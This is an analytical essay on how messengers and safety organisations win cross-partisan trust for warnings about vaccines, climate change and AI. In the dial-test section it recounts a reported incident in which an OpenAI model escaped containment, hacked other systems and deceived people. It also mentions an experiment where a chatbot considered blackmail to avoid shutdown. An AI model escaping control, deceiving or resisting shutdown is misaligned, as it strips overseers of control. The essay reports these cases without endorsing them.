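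Kahan and colleagues thought that deliberately staging unexpected pairings was "unrealistic and likely self-defeating", because people who suspect manipulation will trust the message less. They gave the example of Rick Perry, the conservative governor of Texas, who ordered compulsory HPV vaccination in 2007. He looked like an ideal unexpected messenger until the public learned that Merck, which made the vaccine, had contributed to his re-election campaign. The legislature overturned his order. The researchers preferred finding people with varied values who already held the view and letting them speak openly.

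### Republicans who correct Republicans

In *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, Benegal and Scruggs (2018) found that Republicans speaking against their party's interest were the most persuasive source of corrections. They explain the design in *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (The Monkey Cage, 2018). They recruited 970 people for a pilot and 1,338 for the main experiment through Amazon's marketplace for online tasks. Some participants read an article in which a Republican politician disputed the scientific consensus. Others read the same article with a correction attributed to climate scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians.

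Scientists' corrections worked moderately well. Republicans and independents responded best to an unexpected messenger, a Republican, who raised their belief that climate change is serious by up to 15% more than a scientist did. Democrats also agreed with the science more after a correction from a Republican than from a Democrat.

The Republican's credibility may be only part of the explanation. The false claim had also come from a Republican, so the correction showed readers that the party was divided and that a loyal member could accept the science. A Republican who spoke when nobody else in the party had raised the subject might have less effect.

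*The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (2021) reported less encouraging results. It compared types of correction about the threats from COVID-19 and climate change and about the effectiveness of vaccines. Corrections that cited a scientific consensus never worked better than ordinary ones, and partisan messages also had limited effects. Benegal and Scruggs's result is therefore a reason to try Republican messengers, but not to expect a 15% effect from all of them.

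### Endorsing the COVID-19 vaccine

In a 2021 experiment, Sophia Pink and colleagues showed unvaccinated Republicans an endorsement of COVID-19 vaccination by Republican leaders, an endorsement by Democratic leaders, or a neutral message. Those who saw the Republican endorsement reported vaccination intentions 7.0% higher than those who saw the Democratic endorsement and 5.7% higher than those who saw the neutral message. The Democratic endorsement also made Republicans less willing to encourage others to get the vaccine.

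*Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele and colleagues, 2021) tested two videos on 387 unvaccinated Trump voters, one of Trump endorsing the vaccine and one of an expert giving facts, and compared both with a control group. Trump's video raised the odds of people saying "yes" rather than "no" to getting vaccinated by 85%. The share saying yes would rise by less than 85%. For example, if one in five people with a firm answer would otherwise have said yes, the video would raise that to just under one in three.

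*Endorsements vs. information* found that Trump's endorsement lowered vaccination intentions on average, which seems to conflict with these results. The inclusion of Democrats in that average explains part of the conflict, since a campaign that reaches only Republicans can avoid much of the harm. But in the spring of 2021, the same researchers tested eight endorsers or pairs of endorsers, including Trump, the basketball star LeBron James and the news anchor Jorge Ramos, on unvaccinated adults. None produced a clear average gain.

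The format may explain the rest of the difference. *Endorsements vs. information* used a survey question that described a vaccine and added one line saying who endorsed it, while Robertson's participants watched a recording of Trump endorsing a vaccine. A Republican who sees the recording knows that the endorsement is real, but one who reads about an endorsement in a survey may doubt it. All these studies measured what people said they intended to do, and some who said they would get vaccinated may not have done so.

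### Trump on YouTube

Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, used Trump as the messenger and counted vaccinations to measure the effect. He was a reasonable choice because, in a survey of unvaccinated Republicans in August and September 2021, 40% had a great deal of confidence in his advice about the vaccine, compared with 23% for their own doctor's advice and 11% for the scientific community's.

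The researchers made a 27-second advertisement from news footage. In the first three seconds, a local Fox presenter says Trump is urging all Americans to get the vaccine. Trump then recommends it himself in a Fox News interview. The opening mattered because viewers could skip the advertisement after five seconds. About 41% watched at least ten seconds, and 12% watched all of it.

The trial ran from 14 to 31 October 2021 in counties where less than half the population had been vaccinated. According to Stanford University (2022), the team assigned 1,083 counties to receive the advertisement and 1,085 similar ones to go without. The advertisement reached six million viewers. Google's software placed it most often on Fox News's YouTube channel, which accounted for only about 2% of placements.

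The final analysis covered 1,014 of the counties that received the advertisement. On average, each recorded 103 more first doses than it otherwise would have, or about 104,000 in all. The advertising cost $96,409, so each extra first dose cost a little under a dollar. Larsen and colleagues also estimated that the campaign prevented 839 deaths, or one for every $115 spent, on the strong assumption that everyone who got a first dose completed the course.

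The estimate of 103 has a standard error of 79, which makes it very uncertain. The usual 95% interval is

103 ± 1.96 × 79 ≈ −52 to 257

so the advertisement could have had no effect or even reduced vaccinations slightly. A trial this noisy has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 220 vaccinations per county, twice what the researchers found. They reported a *p*-value of 0.097 from a one-tailed test, which considers only the possibility of an increase. Since other endorsements had lowered people's intentions, a two-tailed test seems safer, and it would double the figure to about 0.19. The result also weakened when the researchers gave larger counties more weight.

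NC State's *How Partisan Politics Could Help Public Health* (2023) said that the advertisements "did lead to an increase in vaccinations", which is a firmer claim than these numbers support. The estimate also implies that about one viewer in 58 got vaccinated because of a short advertisement that most people skipped. Advertisements usually change behaviour much less than that, so the true effect was probably smaller.

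A health department might still sensibly run the advertisement before anyone is sure that it works, because it is cheap. Even at the low end of the researchers' 90% range, a vaccination cost about $59, compared with estimates of $68 and $82 for state vaccine lotteries. But the trial is weak evidence about unexpected messengers because it didn't test the same message from someone else. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that they may simply have made a good advertisement.

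The difference between the two groups of counties grew towards the end of the campaign, peaked about two weeks afterwards and then began to shrink. The estimates by then were too imprecise to establish whether the shrinkage was real. If it was, some viewers had only got vaccinated earlier than they would have anyway.

The estimated effect was also smaller, by 259 vaccinations per county, where Trump had won more than 69.4% of the vote in 2016, though this difference is uncertain too. His most loyal supporters may have felt more pressure from neighbours to refuse the vaccine.

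### Climate advertisements in two districts

Another field trial measured beliefs about climate change. In the summer of 2019, Matthew Goldberg and colleagues at Yale ran a video campaign designed to persuade Republicans. They placed the videos on Facebook, YouTube and other websites in two congressional districts, one near St. Louis and one near Atlanta, that The Journalist's Resource describes as competitive.

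The videos featured four people:

- Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist and evangelical Christian
- Ron Keys, a retired Air Force general, who spoke about military bases threatened by rising seas
- Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman
- Jerry Taylor, the Republican head of a centrist think tank

The researchers randomly chose which ZIP codes would receive the videos. They surveyed 1,600 people before the month-long campaign and a different 1,600 afterwards, half of them from ZIP codes that had received the videos. People in those ZIP codes saw about seven videos on average. The table shows the answers after the campaign.

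| Belief about global warming | Republicans, with videos | Republicans, without | Democrats, with videos | Democrats, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is real | 40% | 33% | 93% | 87% |
| Humans cause it | 29% | 19% | 85% | 76% |
| It will harm future generations | 41% | 25% | Not given | Not given |

The second survey included 540 Republicans. If they were evenly divided between the two groups, a difference of about eight points could easily be due to chance, so the 7-point rise in belief that warming is real is doubtful. The 10-point and 16-point differences are more convincing. The true margins of error are somewhat wider, because neighbours in the same ZIP code tend to resemble each other.

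This is good evidence that advertisements can change beliefs outside a laboratory, where people also see many posts that contradict them. As in the YouTube trial, though, no comparison group saw the same facts from a more predictable speaker, such as a Democratic senator. The videos also went to people who were relatively easy to persuade. Grist reports that an advertising company used models to find conservatives "in the middle of the spectrum on climate change beliefs". The same campaign might do much less in a strongly Republican district.

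The researchers did not measure how long the effects lasted. If a 10-point gain halved every two weeks, it would be less than one point after eight weeks, and an advertising campaign in August would have little influence on an election in November.

### What the messenger risks

Bob Inglis knew the audience for his video well because he had once belonged to it. In the Christian Science Monitor's *GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change*, he says that in his early years in Congress, all he knew about climate change was that Al Gore wanted action on it, "and that was the end of the inquiry for me". Trips to Antarctica and the Great Barrier Reef helped change his mind. He lost his seat in a Republican primary in 2010, after calling for action on climate change.

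His defeat made his sincerity hard to doubt, but it also meant that Republicans no longer heard the warning from a sitting congressman, and it showed other Republicans the risk of giving it. Benegal and Scruggs suggest that such messengers persuade partly because they are rare and have something to lose. If so, the risk that makes them convincing also limits how many of them there are.

An unexpected messenger can also become predictable by repeating a warning. When a conservative first warns about AI, listeners may reasonably ask what changed this person's mind. By the twentieth warning, they may see the speaker as someone who always warns about AI, or who has joined the other side. They then learn less from the warning, even if the speaker is just as sincere as before.

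Trump was powerful enough to survive disagreeing with his supporters, but conservative crowds still booed him loudly when he endorsed vaccines and boosters in the autumn of 2021. He did little to publicize his support for vaccination after leaving office, so the researchers had to assemble their advertisement from old clips.

Organisations can be reluctant too. Steven Greene, who worked on the YouTube trial, says in *Study suggests partisan politics could help public health* (2023) that the team talked to social media and pharmaceutical companies about a larger campaign that would use Trump to promote boosters. The companies "proved very hesitant" to work with him. They may have feared for their reputations. A safety group whose staff and donors dislike a politician could easily face the same problem.

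### Jobs, children or extinction

Research on AI warnings has begun with tests of wording. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Two of the four authors worked for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for AI regulation. The others worked for the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The acknowledgements mention no outside funder, so this was apparently the organisations' own project.

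The survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. A typical respondent therefore saw each message about three times. This method stops people from rating everything highly, as they often do when they score each message separately.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest success and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about extinction came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups. People aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth.

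Trippenbach and colleagues suggest several reasons: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and find it hard to relate to a danger outside their experience. These explanations are plausible, but the survey did not test them, and the researchers acknowledge that they lack direct evidence that the explanations apply to AI.

A ranking also can't show how persuasive any message is. Suppose a message about jobs would get 12 people in 100 to sign a petition and one about extinction would get 11. If respondents could sense that small difference, they would consistently rank extinction lower, just as they would if it got no signatures. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about extinction raised people's belief in the danger, so a message about extinction can rank below one about jobs and still be persuasive.

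The order may have changed since the survey. Trippenbach and colleagues argued that years of prominent warnings about extinction had not mobilised the public. Eleven months later, Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew an enormous audience. Many people were clearly willing to look at the subject, though viewing a post is not the same as signing a petition.

People in focus groups cared deeply about their jobs, the winning theme, but seldom connected the risk with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A message can therefore seem compelling without giving people a reason to contact a legislator.

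### An incident instead of an authority

The research firm Engagious ran dial tests of longer scripts in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each passage, then took part in a discussion. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) does not name the client or give the number of participants. The firm wrote one script in favour of safety rules and called the other the "opposition" script, so the client probably supported regulation.

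The first round used a script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason people should worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Conservatives may have taken the executives' warnings as advertising or disliked the men, but the findings don't show which.

Between the rounds, more details emerged about an OpenAI model that had escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, then hacked others and engaged in deception. Engagious calls this the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models. For the second round, the firm replaced the three executives with an account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that warnings of future dangers no longer seemed like fearmongering.

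A conservative who distrusts Altman can still accept that his company's model broke into someone else's computers, but participants had only the script's account of the incident and had to trust that it was accurate.

The test also can't isolate the effect of the incident, because the second script differed in other ways. It acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. It also called AI "dehumanizing" and dropped the claim that AI made people "dumber", which had failed because users didn't think it applied to them. Engagious didn't report assigning people to the two scripts at random. A proper experiment would give some people the executives' warnings, some the incident, some both and some neither, then ask the same people again a month later.

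Conservatives were also more willing to accept specific rules than "more regulation" in general. These included government tests of AI systems, mandatory incident reports, and a switch to turn off AI in a crisis. This fits the earlier research on solution aversion, since a specific test may remind people less of bureaucracy than the word "regulation" does. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

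### Agreement on a different subject

Engagious found in its first round that people supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. This is good news for a campaigner who only wants the rules passed, but it also means that people's support doesn't show whether they believed the warning. For example, one proposal gave citizens more say over data centres, which would please someone worried about electricity bills but do little to stop a model from escaping human control.

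A message about jobs or children can also win support for measures that don't address other AI risks. A parent who hears that a chatbot encouraged a teenager's suicide may demand age limits, and a worker worried about layoffs may demand retraining. Neither measure would reveal whether a model can help someone build a weapon. A safety group's report that new wording won over conservatives is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what they now agree with.

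Trippenbach and colleagues accept that campaigns about everyday harms might lead only to symbolic measures, but argue that the right response to those harms can also help against larger ones. A law passed to protect children might require tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same system to look for more dangerous abilities. The researchers compare this to environmental policy, which grew out of separate concerns about air, wildlife and energy.

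This could work if the law is broad enough. An audit that only checks how a chatbot talks to children would need new tests, different experts and probably new legal powers before it could cover weapons or loss of control. Legislators might also think they had dealt with AI and move on. Campaigners who want the broader protection have to ask for it in the first bill and explain why it is there.

Groups risk their credibility if they hide their main concern. A group that talks only about children in public but mostly about extinction in private would give opponents the kind of evidence that critics of effective altruism found in old forum posts. Engagious's second script avoided this problem by starting with present harms, moving to the incident, and then stating the catastrophic risk openly.

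## How safety organisations have tried to keep trust across parties

Hidden donors can damage a safety group as badly as a hidden agenda. To stay credible with both parties, groups that warn about AI have disclosed their funders, changed their funding sources, and allied with conservatives and religious groups. They have also had to decide what to say about effective altruism (EA), whether to leave assessment to bodies with a more mixed membership, and whether to endorse candidates or policies. Few studies have tested these practices directly, so most of the evidence comes from case histories and experiments on related questions.

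### Saying who pays

Disclosing funding answers the charge that someone is secretly paying for safety warnings. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* is a good example. It reports that Coefficient Giving, the main EA-linked funder, had given the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) more than $10.5 million by early 2024, and adds in the same paragraph that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Readers can then decide how far to discount the article.

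Honesty of this kind may make a group somewhat less persuasive. In the chatbot experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, true statements about ChatGPT's training data and Sam Altman's politics cut the chatbot's effect by 28%. Naming a charitable funder would probably have a smaller effect, since it mentions no party, but nobody seems to have measured this for AI warnings.

Paid videos are a harder test, because viewers come for a creator they already trust. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* explains why safety groups buy them. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and a ControlAI-sponsored episode of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to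 spend $100,000 a month.

Viewers of such a video need to know that it was sponsored, who paid for it, and where the sponsor gets its money. Hank Green, the host behind SciShow, has spoken publicly about his paid work with ControlAI, and told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". ControlAI had evidently paid for airtime rather than his agreement, but someone who saw only the sponsored episode might not realise that.

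The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder said in a video on 5 September 2026 that a lobbying firm had offered her a high fee to say AI would destroy humanity, according to the Chinese site Huxiu. She said the firm would not name its client and had already written the script, chosen the papers she should cite and decided how frightened she should look. She refused. This is one person's account, and without the client's name nobody can tell whether a safety group was behind the offer. Still, critics who called the alarm later that month a paid campaign could cite her account.

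The industry's side has been no more open. Model Republic found that most of the posts it traced to the marketing company Urban Legend showed no sign of sponsorship. Only three of the AI articles promoted in those campaigns took a cautious view of the technology. Regulators do little about such posts. *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026) mentions a California case in which a candidate for governor had paid influencers who didn't disclose it. The state's ethics commission investigated and closed the case without fines. A safety group could therefore probably hide its sponsorship without being penalised, so disclosing it gives viewers some evidence that the group is honest.

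Viewers still can't tell from a funding disclosure whether a video is accurate. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", a detail he had found deep in the research paper. The video then reached 10 million views. Those viewers could not have learned how artificial the experiment was from even a complete funding notice.

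### More donors, or different ones

A group can answer the charge that one rich person controls it by finding more donors, but a simple count of donors is misleading. Economists who study concentrated markets use a better measure, which works for donors too:

effective number of donors = 1 ÷ (sum of the squares of each donor's share)

A group that gets 80% of its money from one donor and 5% from each of four others has five donors, but its effective number of donors is 1 ÷ (0.8² + 4 × 0.05²), or about 1.5. If the group cuts the main donor's share to 40% and gets 10% from each of six others, the effective number rises to about 4.5.

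The formula assumes that the donors decide independently. Shultz (2026) complains in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that Anthropic's sale of shares has made millionaires and billionaires of employees who are effective altruists or at least curious about the movement. If those six new donors all work at Anthropic, the group now depends on an AI company instead of a philanthropist.

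Another option is to keep the organisations' finances separate. CAIS tried this with Humans First, a group it set up to organise ordinary people around AI. Instead of a grant, CAIS gave the group a loan to be repaid from donations. By the summer of 2026, Humans First had not repaid it, and its chair, Amy Kremer, would not tell Transformer how large it was. The unpaid loan looks much like a grant, and keeping its size secret also loses the benefit of disclosure.

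Finding new donors takes time, and a young group that refuses its only large donor may have to close. The case for diversifying rests mainly on the reasoning that a group with several donors can judge more independently, since no study has compared how audiences respond to groups with one donor and groups with many.

### A statement and a vote

Safety organisations can answer the charge that a warning belongs to the other political side by forming coalitions with conservatives and religious groups. Members of these groups are also unexpected messengers, who can persuade people the usual speakers can't reach.

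In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI.

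Bannon's signature is almost no evidence about whether superintelligence is dangerous, because he has no special knowledge of it, but it does show his listeners that one of their own can hold this view. Attracting such a wide range of signatories required a vague statement, which did not make them agree on who would judge the scientific consensus or how to enforce a ban. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that the allies who later endorsed a similar declaration don't necessarily share the safety movement's worst fears. The list is good evidence that prominent people on both sides will sign the same statement, but it is weak evidence of influence, since protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters were still asking in November 2026 for a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI.

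The other coalition got Congress to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. House Republicans had included the ten-year moratorium in a budget bill they passed in May 2025. Republican governors, attorneys general from both parties, child-safety campaigners and Bannon objected. Republican senator Marsha Blackburn briefly accepted a five-year compromise, then abandoned it and moved to strike the moratorium from the bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

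That number exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, also voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. Thom Tillis cast the only vote to keep it. He insisted in 2026 that the danger from AI was "not a hoax", so a senator can take a warning seriously and still want one set of national rules.

The coalition held together because its members didn't need to agree about AI. A governor defending his state's powers and a parent worried about chatbots could both oppose the moratorium, much as Idaho's legislators agreed about secret software after they stopped arguing about race. But a coalition like this may be unable to agree on a bill of its own. By December 2025, when President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, Congress had still not passed a national law to replace them. The vote shows that a cross-party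 alliance can beat the industry. It is unclear how much safety groups contributed, because many of the other opponents would have fought the moratorium anyway.

### "Infiltration"

Humans First is an example of a safety group helping to build the conservative half of a coalition. Joe Allen, a writer and former editor on Bannon's programme, discussed the idea in 2025 with Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run CAIS. Two people from CAIS incorporated Humans First in January 2026, and it launched in March with one coalition for the left and another for the right. Kremer, a founder of the Tea Party movement, led the coalition for the right. She had helped to organise the Trump rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

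The arrangement lasted about a month. In April, Humans First became a purely conservative organisation under Kremer, and the left coalition began to split off. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that left and right operate too differently to share a group. Allen, who had wanted a nonpartisan movement, left the organisation.

Conservative critics said that effective altruists had disguised their own programme to deceive the right. In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, Jordan Schachtel complains that the Humans First website doesn't mention the effective altruists who founded the group, and that they now "operate in the shadows". David Sacks shared an article by Schachtel and called Humans First "a censorship power play". His post received more than 21 million views, according to *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Becoming openly conservative didn't end the criticism,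 and Berrien's *Fake MAGA?*, published in the conservative Daily Wire, says the group only "poses as conservative" and uses a left-wing network to arrange its protests.

Kremer replied that she had not known what effective altruism was until a couple of months earlier. She said of Dustin Moskovitz, the billionaire behind Coefficient Giving, "We have not taken any money from him." She added that he had not given to CAIS for several years and that Humans First was already separate when she joined.

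The critics are right about where the group came from. Moskovitz's philanthropy gave CAIS millions, CAIS lent money to Humans First, and the website should have said so. Kremer's denial is true only of direct gifts. But "infiltration" also implies that somebody planted the members' opinions, and the evidence for that is poor. Kremer had been a conservative activist since 2009, and polls had found Republicans worried about AI years before the group existed. Allen doesn't share the fear of extinction and thinks the people he calls doomers exaggerate. Schachtel also has an interest that readers should know about, though it doesn't refute his claims. He advises Innovation Council Action, a political group linked to Sacks, and Model Republic found that influencers who were probably paid had promoted his articles.

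The Bull Moose Project, a group that supports Trump's "America First" politics, told readers that EA-linked organisations hired Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover". If those organisations had hired only Democrats, the same critics could have called them partisan, so hiring Republicans is no evidence for the accusation.

The alliance has also caused some distrust on the left. Kremer denied that Trump lost the 2020 election and helped spread the claim that Obama was not born in the United States, so many people will consider her a bad judge of evidence. Some progressives who wanted to join a protest in New Jersey wrote to its local organiser, worried about what else Humans First stood for. Spitfire News criticised one of the group's organisers for praising Blackburn's AI plan, because the site suspects that Blackburn's online safety bill is really meant to keep children away from information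 about LGBTQ people. More than 30 people turned up in New Jersey, but few knew much about Humans First beyond its name. They had come to stop a data centre, which suggests that nobody had paid or fooled them, but also that their attendance is weak evidence of what conservatives think about extinction.

Humans in Control, a newer group that plans cross-party organising before the 2028 election, has been more open about its origins. Its founders announced it on the EA Forum (EA Forum's *Advocacy* lists the post). Critics will easily find its connection to effective altruism, but they can't claim the group hid it.

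### To use the name or drop it

Organisations with roots in EA also have to decide whether to acknowledge the label. Anthropic's leaders have denied being members of the movement, but critics still list their remaining ties to it. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. According to the post, they want large organisations and political alliances, and a niche ideology gets in the way. It describes going too far in this direction as dangerous.

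Some prefer to keep the connection to effective altruism (EA) explicit. In *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, the web programme director of the careers charity 80,000 Hours argues that the web team should keep teaching EA's ideas and encouraging readers to join the community, although the charity now focuses on AI. Being open about the connection answers the charge of hiding it, but readers who dislike the movement may leave before they reach the argument about AI.

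No experiment has compared the two approaches. The 2015 forum posts in which members advised each other to be quiet about AI show the risk of concealment, because critics were still quoting them years later. Listing ties plainly seems safer than denying them or declaring loyalty. Someone who never shared EA's views can honestly say so, but someone who dropped the name last year and kept the funder, the friends and the ideas should expect listeners to ask why.

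### Who should lead?

People who fear AI also disagree about whether effective altruists should lead the response. Williams published his case against them on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. He thinks the movement is too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and he wants "humanists" to lead instead.

Some people who know the companies well support the first complaint. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community and many from EA. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

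But EA funding has not stopped every recipient from criticising the industry. The day before the share sale, CAIS led a public statement about the risks Anthropic was taking, which more than 1,000 people have signed, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). EA donors invested early in Anthropic but also funded one of its loudest critics, so the charge of simple loyalty to the industry fits the movement poorly.

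AI safety advocates disagree partly about strategy. Scott Alexander opposes what he calls "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA), in which worried employees resign and warn the world. He wants the more careful companies to be able to reach dangerous AI first and use their lead to make it safer. Vitalik Buterin, who has donated heavily to AI safety, replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this amounts to the same thing as the jingoistic plan to race ahead because we are the good guys. He thinks the Bay Area's AI thinkers have moved from building large coalitions to trusting small ones. This shift affects credibility because a small group that plans to build the technology needs everyone else to trust its motives, while a large coalition can include people who don't trust each other. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* draws a similar line between people who rely on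 companies to regulate themselves and people who want binding standards like those for medicines.

Those who want EA to keep a leading role respond that if the movement's ideas and money shaped the field, its members shouldn't pretend otherwise. They also argue that retreat rewards the attack, since opponents who see one name abandoned will attack the next, and "humanist" could become an insult too. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* goes further and urges the movement to take on more of the problems that advanced AI will bring, such as concentrated power and the welfare of AI systems. The September memo used the subject of AI welfare to make effective altruists look strange.

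Both replies are fair, but they are arguments against hiding EA's role, while Williams's complaint is about who leads. Effective altruists could acknowledge everything they have funded and still let people without ties to AI companies speak for the cause. Such people are not rare. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 10% or higher.

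### Assessment by a mixed body

A survey only counts opinions, so a sceptic can still object that the same group produces and checks the evidence. One answer is to have a body whose members come from many sides check it. The best-known example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, so it may describe the effects of a given amount of warming but not recommend a particular tax. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain, follows a similar rule.

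| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | Hundreds of volunteer scientists | About 100 experts, led by Yoshua Bengio |
| Role of governments | Approve the summary line by line | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts |
| Final say over the text | Governments and scientists together, for the summary | The writers |
| Full assessments | Every five to eight years | Roughly every year |
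| Recommends policies | No | No |

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which makes it unusually hard to label the panel as factional. Oil exporters and low-lying island states have agreed to the same sentences, and a government can't easily dismiss a text that its own delegates approved. This process also makes the panel slow and cautious. In 2007, its main projections of sea-level rise left out the possibility that ice sheets would flow faster, because the science was not settled. In 2014, governments removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income.

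The AI report gave up some of that protection for speed, and even a yearly report has trouble keeping up with AI development. Before the first full edition appeared in January 2025, Bengio had to add a note about a new OpenAI model whose test results had come out after the writing was finished. The United States backed that edition but not the next one, in February 2026. Bengio was also entitled to sign the statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, but because he did, a critic can now ask whether the chair of a neutral report has already chosen a remedy.

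There is only weak evidence that such bodies win over hostile audiences. The IPCC had followed its rule for decades while the partisan gap on climate change in the United States grew to 54 points. The gap might have been wider without the rule, and the panel probably did more to keep governments talking than to persuade voters. Orchinik and colleagues' experiments also suggest that some people see near-unanimity as a sign of bias. A panel that includes known sceptics and publishes their dissent might reduce that suspicion, but this needs testing.

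Organisations that do technical work also receive political labels. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) includes METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, in "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts". It cites the METR chief executive's support for open borders and METR's work with the RAND Corporation. Neither fact is relevant to whether METR's measurements are right. Other laboratories could check the measurements by repeating them.

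### Staying out of elections

Endorsing no candidates helps a group answer the charge that its warnings are campaign advertising. Of the six practices, this one has the best evidence. When *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden, Trump supporters who learned of it trusted the journal much less, and the endorsement barely helped Biden. American charities are not allowed to endorse candidates, so their silence doesn't show that they are impartial, but it does avoid this loss of trust.

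Groups that can legally take part in elections can support candidates from both parties. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates of both parties who favour rules for AI. Backing both sides makes it harder to call the cause Democratic, but critics can instead allege regulatory capture because the money came from an AI company.

Silence about policies is harder to justify. CAIS's one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction named no remedy, which let the heads of AI companies sign it and continue building AI. The climate scientist in Kotcher's study could call for carbon limits without losing credibility, so a specialist can probably recommend a remedy closely tied to the evidence without losing much credibility. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field's preference for working behind the scenes left a vacuum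 that industry lobbyists and populist politicians are filling.

### One funder, one warning

A hypothetical group of twelve people tests AI models for dangerous biological knowledge and gets 80% of its budget from a single EA funder. The group finds that a popular model gives real help with making a pathogen more dangerous, and it wants to warn Congress and the public.

A safety group should first tell the company and the responsible government agency in private, so that they can start on a fix before publication. Then it has to decide whether to name its funder. Suppose that naming the funder would reduce the warning's persuasive effect by 15%, and that hiding it would make no difference unless a journalist found out, in which case the reduction would be 60%. Hiding the funder would then be more persuasive on average only if the chance of discovery were below 25%. Large EA funders publish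 many of their grants, so the true chance is close to 100%. Readers are also entitled to the information, regardless of its effect on persuasion. The group should name the funder on the first page, give the funder's share of its budget, and state whether the funder saw the draft.

Disclosure won't persuade a reader who thinks effective altruists are alarmists. On the earlier figures, the group's warning would raise that reader's estimate of the risk only from 10% to 12.5%, which is below the 15% needed to justify the precaution. If a laboratory with no effective altruist funding repeats the test and gets the same result, and the reader considers that laboratory careful, the estimate rises to 36%. Repeating the test could take six weeks. If the laboratory gets a different result, the group learns of its mistake before its opponents do.

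It would be better for the group to brief Republican and Democratic offices on the same day, and let any legislator who is convinced say so, than to seek a conservative organisation's signature. The signature would be quicker to get, but it adds no evidence unless the organisation's staff have examined the test, and if the group paid for it, critics would have another example like Humans First. Finding other donors would take a year or more, so the group should start now, without delaying the warning. If reporters ask about EA, the director can say only how many of the staff belong to the movement.

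If the group thinks the law should require such tests before a model's release, it can publish that proposal in a separate paper on the same day. A senator who dislikes regulation can then reject the proposal and still accept the finding. If the danger is too urgent to wait six weeks, the group should publish at once and give qualified outsiders everything they need to repeat the test, accepting that suspicious readers may stay at 12.5% until an outsider has repeated it.
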